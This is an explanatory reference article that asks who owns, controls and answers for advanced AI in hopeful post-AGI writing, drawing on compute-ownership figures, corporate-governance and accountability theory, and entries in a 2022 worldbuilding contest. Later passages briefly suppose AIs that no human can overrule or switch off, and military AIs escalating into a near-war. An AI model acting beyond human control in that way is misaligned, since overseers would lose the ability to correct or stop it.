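# Who controls advanced AI in positive depictions of life after AGI

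## Hopeful pictures of the future and today's owners of AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Novelists, philosophers and, more recently, AI company executives have described what society might be like once it exists. Much of this writing is frightening, but some describes a hopeful future in which people live longer, work less and have fewer reasons to fight. All such essays, contest entries, forecasts and stories can be called "post-AGI depictions".

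In an invented example of a hopeful story, set in 2045, a woman in a small town wakes with chest pain and talks to an AI doctor that serves everyone on earth, free and at any hour. It correctly identifies the problem and books a surgeon. The story describes the doctor's manner, the woman's relief and the fall in deaths from heart disease, but not whose data centre the doctor runs in or who can change its instructions. If somebody changed them overnight so that the doctor favoured one company's drugs or stopped answering in one country, a reader could not tell who had done it or who could make them stop.

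Many hopeful depictions have this gap, though nobody seems to have published a count, so this claim rests on individual cases. The gap may be innocent, since a writer describing one day in one life in a thousand words has little room to fill it. The writer may also be assuming, without saying so, that control over AI will spread by itself, that institutions will hold those who control it accountable, or that who controls it will not matter once machines are safe and goods are plentiful.

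Sharma and Monalisa ask who controls the institutions that build AI now, a question missing from the hopeful pictures of the future. Their opinion column in the *Indian Express* followed the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning. They argue that voters can remove a government but cannot see into the companies that make the most consequential decisions about AI. The column presents an argument without data and concerns 2026, but an author writing about 2045 still has to assume that someone settled the question of control by then.

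### Kinds of depiction

Some hopeful depictions of the future come from worldbuilding contests, in which entrants invent a detailed and consistent world. For the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition*, which offered up to $100,000 in prizes, 144 teams imagined a 2045 in which AGI had existed for at least five years and the world was not dystopian. Each team wrote a year-by-year timeline, two accounts of a day in somebody's life and short answers to a set of prompts, and added a piece of art, music or video. The institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, also specified an uneasy balance of power among the United States, the European Union and China, with no major wars. Its background conditions did not mention any company or owner of the AI systems, so the teams had to decide who owned them or leave the question open.

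Leaders of AI companies have written some of these hopeful pictures. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace* in 2024, and Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, published *The Gentle Singularity* in 2025. The question of who controls advanced AI is partly about them, which is unusual for writers on the subject.

Analytic visions of the future make arguments rather than tell stories. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what people would live for in a world where technology has solved humanity's practical problems, and largely sets aside how humanity might get there. An author can deliberately leave out who controls such a world in order to address one problem at a time.

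Other authors write forecasts as stories, with dates and a plot. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, follows a fictional AI company month by month and then splits into two endings. Humanity survives in only one of them. Authors who write this way find it hard to avoid saying who gives the orders, because the plot depends on it.

Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which began in 1987, depict a civilisation without money or scarcity. Banks makes clear that vastly intelligent machines called Minds are mostly in charge, and the humans seem content with that.

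### From the chip to the patient

An AI doctor would consist of a trained model and the computers that run it. Developers train a model by having computers process enormous amounts of text and other data and adjust billions of numbers until the model's answers improve. The final numbers, called the model weights, form a very large file. Anyone who has the file and enough compute (the chips, data centres and power needed to train and run AI) can run the model. A frontier developer is an organisation that trains the most capable systems of its time.

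Between a chip and a patient stand several firms, each with something to withhold.

The chain starts with the chip designer. Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry; Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design others. When a designer cannot meet demand, it decides which buyers wait. Its government can also decide who gets chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that after the United States tightened its controls on one Nvidia chip, official exports to China paused and Huawei became China's leading source of AI computing power, at least going by the chips' specifications on paper. In November 2026, Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter still included no sales of data-centre compute to China, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese news digest.

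Nvidia owns no chip factories and relies on other companies to make its chips, mainly Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which also manufactures for several of Nvidia's competitors. TSMC can withhold production capacity, and an earthquake or a blockade could cut it off for nearly everyone at once. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic named this dependence as a significant vulnerability in the prospectus for its stock-market listing.

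The data-centre owner, who buys the chips, houses them and supplies the electricity, also has control. It can refuse to renew a contract, raise the rent or take the machines back for its own use. Elon Musk raised that last possibility in May 2026, when his company SpaceX, which had absorbed his AI developer xAI, leased its Colossus data centres to Anthropic. He described a 180-day lease, with 90 days' notice on either side after that, and said that if compute became very scarce "we might need it back at some point" (quoted in NDTV's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX-Anthropic Deal Has An Expiry Date*, 2026). The two companies have since amended the terms. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, found two agreements in Anthropic's October filing, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either party can give notice on one from January 2027 and leave by early April, and can give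 notice on the other from March 2027 and leave by the end of May. An AI doctor running on those machines could therefore lose them about three months after SpaceX gave notice.

The developer holds the weights and writes the model's standing instructions. It can refuse a customer, offer a weaker version, change how the model behaves or retire it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as its Claude Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic sells it only to organisations that it has vetted, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). OpenAI limits its GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports. There are good reasons for both restrictions, but in each case the developer decides who qualifies. None of the eight November models on TecAdmin's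 list is available for download, so customers have to send their requests to somebody else's computers. Anthropic promises not to retire Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027, which would give a clinic that built its service around the model one year of certainty.

The user is at the end of the chain and can refuse to pay. This gives a health ministry with fifty million patients some bargaining power. The woman with chest pain has much less, because she did not choose the model, probably does not know which one it is, and cannot make her doctor switch to another.

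### Who holds what in late 2026

Three American companies released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Google released three Gemini 4 models between 10 and 18 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. PYMNTS reported that Fable 5.2 took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, with 65 points, overtaking Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI then claimed a higher score than Fable 5.2 on a different test, under conditions it chose. First place is a poor guide to who controls advanced AI because it can change within weeks, and how closely rivals and freely downloadable models follow the leader is disputed.

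Ownership of compute changes more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that five American "hyperscalers" (companies that run very large data centres), Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, the latest date in its series, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter, equivalent to some five million Nvidia H100 chips, mostly in chips of its own design. All Chinese companies together own just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and computers they rent abroad. Epoch AI pieces these estimates together from company accounts and analysts' reports, but the gap between the hyperscalers and everyone else is far larger than the likely error.

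Some, but not all, of the companies that use this compute to build frontier models also own part of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100 chips that could perform as many operations per second.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (90% range) | Main owners of that compute |
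|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | Meta, its parent |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | SpaceXAI itself |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Google owns far more than its frontier laboratory needs, because it rents much of its compute to outsiders and uses more for search and advertising. So the companies that own the computers may not be the ones that train the best models, and an author who names only one of the two has only partly described who controls AI.

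According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest included compute for smaller developers, image generators and social media recommendation systems. The five developers' share may not stay that low. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the total and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's stock tripled, their share would grow by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and passing 80% in five. Epoch AI calls this illustration naïve and doubts that chip production could keep up. That the two companies' share will rise is less doubtful than how fast, since both have been growing faster than the industry.

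Individual data centers show the same split between owner and user. The November 2026 ranking in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts a campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, first, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment. Colossus 2 in Tennessee follows with 946 megawatts and Stargate Abilene in Texas with 824. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The order of the top two could easily be wrong, because only about four in five of these estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Who owns and uses each site is clearer. Epoch AI lists Amazon as the owner of New Carlisle and Anthropic as its user, and Oracle as the owner of Abilene and OpenAI as its user. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 2 and shares it with a competitor, Anthropic.

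Building on this scale takes money that few organisations have. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, with $220 billion from Amazon, $195–205 billion from Google, $170 billion from Microsoft and $135–145 billion from Meta. Most of the money goes into chips and data centres. The spending has begun to strain even these companies. Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more than they took in during the third quarter, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the *Financial Times*. SpaceX, the newcomer among the big owners, plans to spend $278 billion in 2027.

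The developers that rent compute have committed themselves to these owners for years. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at $895 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, arrives at roughly $800 billion for Anthropic, so the exact sum depends on what one counts. Owners can also depend on the developers. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that SpaceX now earns more than half its money by renting AI compute to those two companies. It could still stop renting to either one, but would lose a lot of revenue.

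Some firms occupy several places in the chain. Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with compute, own shares in it, compete with it and sell its models to their own cloud customers. Those cloud sales made up 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Anthropic conceded in the prospectus that these ties could create conflicts of interest and harm its access to compute. When it listed its shares in November 2026, it also sold about $26.0 billion of them privately to seven companies, FORSMILE reports. The buyers included Nvidia, which designs the chips; an arm of TSMC, which makes them; and Google and Microsoft, which rent them out.

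## What it means to own, control and answer for an AI system

Someone who buys shares in Anthropic owns a small part of the company but cannot rewrite Claude's instructions. The engineers who can rewrite them may own no shares. Other people use Claude without owning it or having any say in how it behaves, and a patient whose doctor consults it may benefit without using it.

Ownership, control, access and benefit are easy to confuse in a description of the future. "By 2040, AI belonged to everyone" could mean that everyone owned the machines, that everyone had a say in what they did, that everyone could use them, or that everyone was better off because of them.

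### Owners without power

Scholars began to distinguish ownership from control about a century ago, when the largest American companies had so many shareholders that hardly any could influence what their company did. The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means made the idea famous in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), where they argued that people who invest in such a company surrender their wealth to those who control it and may receive only a return, "the wages of capital".

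Means (1931) had already set out the definitions and figures behind this argument in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*. He defined owning a business as having interests in it, meaning grounds to expect some benefit from it, and controlling it as having powers over it. When a child inherits a factory, for example, the child owns it, but a guardian holds most of the power over it and may gain very little.

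Means usually judged that a company was controlled by whoever could actually choose most of its board of directors. Owning more than half the shares gives that power, but much less can be enough. The Van Sweringen brothers stacked holding companies, each with a controlling share of the next, and used less than $20 million to control eight railroads with assets of over $2 billion. Where shareholders were very scattered, managers needed hardly any shares. They picked the committee to which shareholders signed over their votes, and the committee elected the directors, so the managers in effect chose their own successors. Means estimated that managers controlled 44% of the 200 largest American companies at the end of 1929, and 58% of the 200 companies' combined wealth. He admitted that many of his classifications were careful guesses.

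Control of an AI system is best understood as the practical ability to decide what it learns to do, who uses it and whether it keeps running. Several organisations may each have part of that ability. For example, an AI developer's board controls the company and, through it, the model. However, the computers that run the model may belong to someone else, who can switch the model off but cannot retrain it without the weights.

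Workers, suppliers, lenders and governments all have some power over a company, so Means reserved the word "control" for the major powers. Even those may be shared, and he thought that in many cases a company's own managers would struggle to say who was in control. An author who writes that a government and a company jointly control an AI system has therefore said who controls it, though readers would learn more from seeing what happens when the two disagree.

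### Use without a say

In the study of forests and farmland, *A Theory of Access* (Ribot and Peluso, 2003) defines access as the ability to benefit from something and property as the right to benefit from it. Someone may have the right to cut wood but no way of getting it to market, and someone else may take the wood without any right to it. Similarly, a clinic with a licence to use an AI doctor but no internet connection has the right to use it but no access to it.

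Some people can also decide whether others have access. Hansen, Myers and Chhotray explain in *Access revisited* that Ribot and Peluso call this power "access control", and that people without it have to spend money, labour or influence to keep their own access. Someone who pays a monthly fee for an AI assistant is keeping their access, which the developer controls because it can close the account.

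The power to decide who gets what can also give someone authority. *Access revisited* describes Milgroom and Ribot's study of a village in Mozambique that had to move out of a national park. The village leader lost his authority because he could no longer allocate land and other resources to his people. If an AI company decided who could see a doctor or get legal advice, it might gain similar authority without anyone appointing it.

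Access and benefit also don't always go together. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found four different goals behind AI companies' promises to "democratise" AI: letting more people use it, letting more people help develop it, sharing the profits, and giving more people a say in how society governs it. These goals can conflict. For example, a public that votes to restrict a dangerous system uses its say in governance to give up some of its access.

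People can benefit from an AI system without having access to it. Seger and colleagues give the example of a system that discovers drugs but could also be used to find new toxins. A few approved researchers could run it in a controlled setting, and the resulting medicines could go to anyone who needed them.

Money can also be shared without sharing control. Under the Windfall Clause, a proposal that Seger and colleagues also discuss, an AI company would promise to donate a meaningful part of its profits if they ever became enormous, for example more than 1% of the world's total economic output. The company could keep this promise in full and still decide by itself what its systems did. A story in which everyone receives a generous income from AI therefore leaves open who controls it, and whoever does may also be able to stop the income.

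### Having to answer for it

If a story names the people in control, a reader might want to know what happens if they do something terrible. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as an official or company, and a forum, such as a court, parliament or auditor. The actor has to explain and justify what it did. The forum can question the actor and judge the answer, and the actor may face consequences.

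Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens includes them because without them the actor is only supplying information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because it would exclude ombudsmen, who investigate complaints against public bodies. Many of them cannot punish anyone, but their findings can lead a parliament to put pressure on a minister, who can put pressure on the agency at fault. A ruined reputation also counts as a consequence.

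By this definition, transparency alone does not make a company accountable. An AI company might publish 300 pages on how its model behaves, including the embarrassing parts. Bovens considers such openness very important because a forum needs information. But the company is accountable only if a particular body examines those pages, demands answers about them and can impose consequences for bad answers. Asking a million users how the model should behave would not be enough either. They would influence the company's decision beforehand, but the company would not have to justify it to them afterwards.

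In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens (2010) distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. People often call an official "accountable" to mean that she is fair, open and conscientious. The head of an AI company could be accountable in this sense even if nobody had the power to question or remove her. The lack of such a check might do little harm until someone worse replaced her.

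*An Interactionist View of Accountability* calls forums "paper tigers" when they have large formal powers but are unwilling or unable to do the monitoring, which takes time and expertise. A fictional Global AI Council with the right to shut down any model would be a paper tiger if its members could not understand what the engineers told them.

Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, point out that states in a balance of power constrain each other by threatening force, but none has to justify its conduct to another. The uneasy balance of power in the Future of Life Institute's contest might stop one side from using AI recklessly, but would not by itself make that side accountable to the others.

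Grant and Keohane are mainly concerned with who is entitled to hold the powerful to account. One view is that it should be those who gave them their power, and another is that it should be those affected by their decisions. The two views can lead to opposite conclusions about the same institution. The World Bank looks accountable on the first view because it answers to the governments that created and fund it. On the second view, it should answer to the poor people affected by its projects.

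An AI company gets its power mainly from its shareholders, who may be happy with a decision that harms everyone else. Grant and Keohane note that multinational companies and states never received their power from anyone remotely representative of the world's population. Holding them accountable only to those who delegated their power would therefore miss most of the problem. But it is hard to define who counts as affected by their decisions. Grant and Keohane observe that if everyone affected had a say, anyone who buys petrol could claim a seat at meetings of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries. An author who wants AI companies to answer to the people they affect has to decide who those people are and how they can make themselves heard.

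### Seven questions to ask of a depiction

The following checklist is this reference's own, and not an established test. Its purpose is to show whether a depiction says who controls AI.

1. Who owns the compute (the chips and data centres)?
2. Who holds the weights? The legal owner may not be the only holder. Seger and colleagues recall that Meta released the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers and others it had vetted, and that a week later someone had leaked them to the public.
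3. Who sets the system's goals and instructions? Somebody chooses what to train the system for, and somebody writes the instructions it follows from day to day.
4. Who decides who may use it? This includes who can close an account or cut off a country.
5. Who can alter or stop it? It matters most whether anyone can do so against the wishes of whoever runs it.
6. To whom do these people answer, and with what sanction? An answer needs both a forum and a consequence.
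7. How did this arrangement grow out of today's? A few companies own most of the world's AI compute today, so a future in which every village owns its share needs some history.

A depiction can answer several of these questions in one sentence. "The health ministry ran its own copy on its own machines, and parliament had sacked the last minister who tampered with it" shows who holds the compute and the weights, and what the sanction for tampering was. It also gives some indication of who can alter the system, but doesn't explain how the ministry got its copy.

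The checklist measures how much an author has said about control, so a depiction of a tyranny could do well on it. For example, "One man owned every data centre, gave every order and answered to nobody" is frightening, but it is a fairly complete answer.

### A hospital that rents its AI

A public hospital rents a model that reads patient records and suggests when each patient can go home. A developer owns the model and runs it in another company's data centre. National law applies to the whole arrangement.

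The data-centre company owns the compute. The developer trains the model, holds its weights and writes its standing instructions. The hospital can add instructions, such as a rule about patients who live alone, but only within limits the developer sets. The developer chooses which hospitals may buy the service, the hospital chooses which staff may use it, and the law might forbid its use for some patients, such as children. The patients have no access to the model, though they may benefit from it.

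Only the developer can change the model, but several organisations can stop it from working at this hospital. The data-centre company can switch off the machines, the developer can end the service, the hospital can cancel its contract and a court can order any of them to stop.

One Sunday night, the developer updates the model. On Monday it begins to suggest sending elderly patients home a day earlier than before. The doctors have found it reliable for two years and mostly agree. By Friday, nine of the patients are back in hospital and one has died.

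It is now hard to say who should answer for the death. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, where so many people contributed to a result that an outsider cannot tell who did what. The doctor signed the discharge form, the hospital bought the model, the developer changed it, and one of the developer's engineers may have approved the change without knowing that hospitals used the model this way. A medical tribunal could examine the doctor's part in the death. A court could instead hold the developer responsible as a company, without having to identify the engineer responsible. The data-centre company kept its machines running all week, as promised, and probably has nothing to answer for.

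The hospital also faces what Bovens calls the problem of many eyes, because it answers to several forums that want different things. The health ministry may have been pressing the hospital to free up beds, and on Wednesday it might have praised the shorter stays that a court would later condemn.

Whether the developer is accountable depends on details that a story is unlikely to mention. Suppose the contract lets the hospital leave at any time but does not oblige the developer to explain its updates. The hospital can then punish the developer by leaving, without learning what went wrong. Grant and Keohane would probably call this accountability, since they include pressure from consumers and investors among the seven kinds they find in world politics. Bovens's definition is stricter and suits the hospital better, because a hospital that leaves without an explanation cannot tell whether the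 next developer's model has the same fault.

Suppose the law requires the developer to record every update and answer an inspector's questions about it, and lets the inspector suspend the model. If the inspector has the time and knowledge to do the job, the developer is accountable by Bovens's definition, because it has to explain itself to someone who can judge the explanation and act on it.

Similar arrangements already exist, so a writer who set a story in 2026 would hardly need to explain where this one came from. If the story were set in 2045, the writer would have to make clear whether the arrangement still existed.

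### Harder cases

Some descriptions of the future seem to settle who controls AI and turn out to leave much of it open.

If anyone can download an AI's weights for free, how widely this spreads control depends on how much compute the model needs. Seger and colleagues describe the image generator Stable Diffusion, which its developer let people download and modify, and which could run on the graphics chips in ordinary computers. If the future's most capable AI were like that, a great many people could control their own copies. If it needed a data centre, most people could not use the weights without permission from someone who owned one. Even with the same weights, a town that can afford to run one copy would have far less power than a company that can run a million.

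Free weights also make the system harder to stop, because once enough people have copies, neither the developer nor a court can recall them all. An author who relies on free weights to prevent tyranny should therefore say what happens when somebody uses a copy to design a toxin.

A second description gives everyone on earth a personal AI, loyal to its user, and has one firm host them all. The firm owns the machines, holds the weights and writes the instructions that all the assistants share, so control may be less widely spread than it seems when each user can tell her own assistant what to do. The firm could change eight billion assistants overnight, and each user would notice only a change in the advice she got, such as a recommendation for a different bank. Whoever the assistant obeys when the user and the firm disagree is in control. The user would be in a much stronger position if she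 could run her assistant at home or move it, with all its memories of her, to a competing host.

In a third, the AI belongs to all humanity, but it is unclear who manages it on humanity's behalf. Eight billion owners would be far more scattered than the shareholders of any company that Means studied, so the managers could find it even easier to choose their own successors.

Another reason for doubt is Grant and Keohane's argument that no global public exists that could hold anyone to account. No legal institution gives such a public the authority to act, they argue, and few people think of themselves as members of one. In a survey of 70 countries during the 1990s, only 15% of respondents identified mainly with their continent or the world as a whole. This may change, and Grant and Keohane accept that people will keep disagreeing about whether a global democracy is possible. An author can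 reasonably imagine one, but then has to say who votes, what they vote on and how they can dismiss the people who run the machines. A smaller solution would be a board of trustees with written duties and a court that could remove them.

Finally, an AI might take orders from nobody, like the Minds in Banks's novels. If it runs its own machines and no human can overrule it, the AI is in control, and an author who says so has answered the question of who controls it. But somebody must have chosen its original goals, and those choices may keep shaping the world long after the people who made them have died.

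Sometimes the AI takes no orders because the people who could give them choose not to. Means's definitions help here because in them control depends on having powers, while management depends on acting. An engineer who keeps an off switch in her desk and never uses it still has some control over the AI, and so would a thief who stole the switch.

If humans can't switch the AI off, it is not accountable to them, however well it behaves. It might explain its decisions, answer every question and admit its mistakes. People could judge its answers but do nothing about a bad one. Other AIs might be able to hold it accountable by questioning it and taking away its machines, but the author would have to include them in the story. Some philosophers would add that people living under such an AI are not free, because they have a master, however kind.

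## Who controls AI in worldbuilding contest entries

Every team in the Future of Life Institute's 2022 worldbuilding contest described the same year under the same rules, so it is easy to compare who controls AI in their entries. By the institute's count, 352 people from 44 countries took part, and 20 teams became finalists. The teams wrote several months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so none of them had seen the AI industry as it is now.

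In its announcement, the Future of Life Institute also said it wanted ideas for policies to investigate and perhaps promote, and that a similar event in 2019 had produced some. It was particularly interested in how a world had avoided an arms race over AI and how people had kept AGI safe and controlled. A team that worked out who should control AI, and how they could gain that control, would have given the institute policy ideas of this kind.

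### What the organisers decided in advance

Two of the organisers explained the ground rules in the Future of Life Institute interview *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). Yelizarova defined AGI as AI at least as good as a human at every task. Aguirre said the organisers had kept the United States, the European Union and China as the main centres of power so that teams could concentrate on what AI had changed. This ruled out both a single world government and a world of countless small powers.

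Aguirre admitted that such powerful AI fitted awkwardly into a world so like our own. He asked the teams to explain how people had kept control of AGI and what institutions they had needed. The rules therefore set the same balance of power for every team.

Some readers of the announcement objected, including one who found it strange that AGI would arrive without changing who held power. An organiser replied that they had wanted a scenario that was "interesting (AGI) but not too interesting", and had tried to vary one thing at a time.

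Another reader worried that teams would reach a good future by assuming convenient facts. People asked in January 2020 for optimistic stories about COVID would have imagined a less contagious virus and more effective masks, and a government that based its policies on those stories would have chosen badly. The reader thought teams should be free to propose very difficult actions, but should not make the world easier than it is. An AI company giving up its machines without a fight could be one such convenient assumption.

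### The thirteen prompts

Teams had less than 250 words for each answer, though the announcement allowed 500 for the one about national power. They also had up to 2,000 words for their two stories, and needed at least 46 dated events in their timeline to avoid a penalty. The announcement numbered 14 prompts. The final form had 13, as The Millennium Project's *2045 World Build Contest* (2022) confirms, because the organisers merged two prompts about human rights. In shortened form, the prompts were:

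1. How has your world kept AGI safe and controlled?
2. Is there one AI system far more powerful than the rest, a few, or many of similar capability?
3. How has your world avoided major arms races and wars?
4. How and where do the US, the EU and China make national decisions, and how has advanced AI changed that?
5. Has the global distribution of wealth become more or less unequal since 2022, by how much, and why?
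6. What major problem has AI solved, and how?
7. What new social institution has played an important role?
8. What new technology other than AI has played an important role?
9. What changes in how countries govern emerging technologies have played an important role?
10. How has AI transformed a sector of your choice?
11. How long do the richest 1% and the poorest 20% live, and why has this changed?
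12. Which human rights do the US and a second country respect better or worse than in 2022, and why?
13. How are people finding fulfilment?

The institute did not ask who owned the AI systems or how the owners were held accountable, though it asked several closely related questions. The prompt about the number of powerful systems covers how capability is distributed, but the number of systems is a poor guide to the number of owners, since one company could own ten equally good systems or several countries could share one.

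Although the prompt about safety used the word "controlled", a team could answer it by explaining how the AI came to do what people wanted, without saying which people. The prompt about national decisions concerned governments, so a team could describe an admirable parliament and leave out the company whose AI advised it. The prompt about governing new technologies gave teams the best opportunity to describe accountability, since they might naturally have mentioned a regulator and its powers.

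### Five worlds and seven questions

Five of the 144 worlds show different ways of dealing with control. They are a chosen sample, so they cannot show how common each approach was. David Wood, who writes about the future, published answers to all the prompts on his blog in *Timeline to 2045* (dw2, 2022). The HARMONIC AGI Team also published answers.

At least three of the five worlds won prizes. *To Light*, by Mako Yass, came first, and the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* (2023) introduces it. *Core Central* came joint second. Seven academics wrote it, some of them from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) outlines the world under the name Meraki. Jackson Wagner and his team wrote *Peace Through Prophecy*, and in *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, Wagner recommends it above its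 rivals.

The table covers all of dw2's answers and seven of the HARMONIC AGI Team's. The prizewinners' columns are based on outlines, so the full entry may contain an answer where those columns have "not stated".

| | *Timeline to 2045* | *Harmonic AGI* | *Peace Through Prophecy* | *Core Central* | *To Light* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the compute? | A few companies in the 2020s, then not stated | Not stated | Probably governments | Not stated | Everyone has a share of all resources |
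| Who holds the weights? | Several companies, until their systems merge | A private US firm at first, then not stated | An international project | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who sets the goals? | Local political leaders, within shared principles | A "political process" | Researchers, under a treaty | Core Central, an AI | An AI that combines everyone's wishes |
| Who decides who may use it? | Not stated | Not stated | The international project | Not stated | Not stated |
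| Who can alter or stop it? | A group of 90 democracies | Not stated | Probably the governments behind the treaty | Not stated | Inspectors, before its release |
| To whom do they answer, and with what sanction? | The 90 democracies, through economic sanctions | Councils and committees, no sanction stated | Governments, no sanction stated | A UN agency, no sanction stated | World leaders, before the AI's release |
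| How did this arise? | Partly explained | Explained until the firm disappears | Explained step by step | Barely explained | Through an alliance of all advanced AI laboratories |

### Companies that disappear into a network

In dw2's world, developers have programmed every advanced AI since the late 2020s never to seize another AI's resources. Each may use only resources that someone has explicitly provided. This implies that someone owns the resources, but dw2 does not say who.

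The AIs then begin to do jobs for one another, and the boundaries between them blur. By the 2040s, nobody distinguishes "the Alphabet AGI" from "the Tencent AGI", and people just call them "the AGI".

Perhaps software could merge like this, but Alphabet, which owns Google, would still have its data centres, chips and electricity contracts unless someone had taken them away, and could presumably still switch the machines off. People may have stopped saying "the Alphabet AGI" only because they no longer notice whose machines they are using.

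In his answer about wealth, dw2 explains that inequality rose in the 2020s partly because very few companies owned the technological platforms, such as the latest AI systems, that made some products better than others. Governments later worked together to close tax loopholes, and voters came to support more redistribution. By the late 2030s, most people have stopped looking for paid work and live on a "universal citizens' dividend" from automated production. The benefits of AI have spread, but dw2 does not mention anyone taking over the companies' machines, so the same few companies could still own them.

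His answer to the problem of accountability is better than most, because AI companies would face an authority more powerful than themselves. A group of 16 democracies replaces the G7 in 2023 and grows to 40 members by 2030 and 90 by 2034. It enforces the "Singularity Principles", a set of recommendations for developing technology responsibly. AI-powered surveillance checks for violations everywhere, and economic sanctions effectively shut down any group that tries to get round the rules, even in countries outside the 90.

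The arrangement still falls a little short of Bovens's definition of accountability, because dw2 does not describe the companies explaining themselves to anyone. It would also become harder to use once the AIs had merged. If "the AGI" gave disastrous medical advice in 2044, the 90 democracies would need to know whom to punish, and Alphabet and Tencent could each blame the other's part of the system. This is the problem of many hands again, and even the engineers might not be able to tell which company's part was at fault.

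The surveillance system would itself give somebody a great deal of power. People distrust it at first, dw2 writes, but come to accept that it gives no unfair advantage to anyone with access to its data. He attributes this to software that draws on cryptographic ideas from discussions of blockchain. This suggests how the system might work, but the data would be so valuable that the idea needs a much fuller explanation.

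The merged AGI serves different purposes in different places, according to the policies of local political leaders. By the mid-2030s, AI has helped improve public discussion, which has persuaded China's leaders to accept fuller democracy, so people in every country have a say in who their leaders are. If China's leaders had not been persuaded, they would have been able to use the same AGI without facing an election.

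The HARMONIC AGI Team also begin with a company. Their AGI grows out of Unity Logic, a "master algorithm" that starts as a private US firm and aims for harmony and cooperation rather than speed or profit. In 2026, state-sponsored bodies in China and Russia and a large technology firm in India announce progress on rival algorithms. Unity Logic becomes AGI first, in 2039, and its rivals' work turns into useful specialised systems.

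The firm does not appear again in the team's answers about safety, war, national power, wealth, refugees and social institutions. The name Unity Logic later refers to a standard that other developers follow and to a collection of tools for language and perception.

The team's answers suggest two things that might have happened to the firm. An overhaul of business ownership that favours worker-owned companies begins in the United States in 2035, so Unity Logic's employees could have owned it by the time it produced AGI. A few hundred engineers could then control the most capable AI in the world. The team also describes a large open-source social network that uses Unity Logic's tools, so the firm might instead have given its technology away, and anyone with enough compute could run a copy. The team does not say which happened, and both would fit the rest of the story.

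This world has some oversight. "Various councils and committees" examine the field for almost 15 years before AGI arrives, and people still decide through politics which projects come first. But the team does not name any of these bodies or say whether any of them could have refused permission, so it is hard to tell what would have happened if the firm had ignored them all in 2038.

### Governments that take over the laboratories

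*Peace Through Prophecy* has the clearest history of the five. It starts in 2024, when China encourages local governments to automate their paperwork with AI. Some provinces go further, and the results are so good that other countries start competing to govern better. Many adopt prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. In the United States, Congress maintains an index of measures such as life expectancy and social trust, and traders bet on whether a proposed law would raise it. A law passes automatically if traders expect it to raise the index and it respects a few basic limits.

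During the 2030s, governments rush to nationalise most leading AI laboratories, and some restrict access to supercomputers. They are still careless about safety. In 2038, American and Chinese military AIs around the South China Sea react to each other's recommendations by proposing increasingly aggressive movements. For about a day, each country believes that the other is invading. The "Flash Crash War" frightens everyone but ends without a real war.

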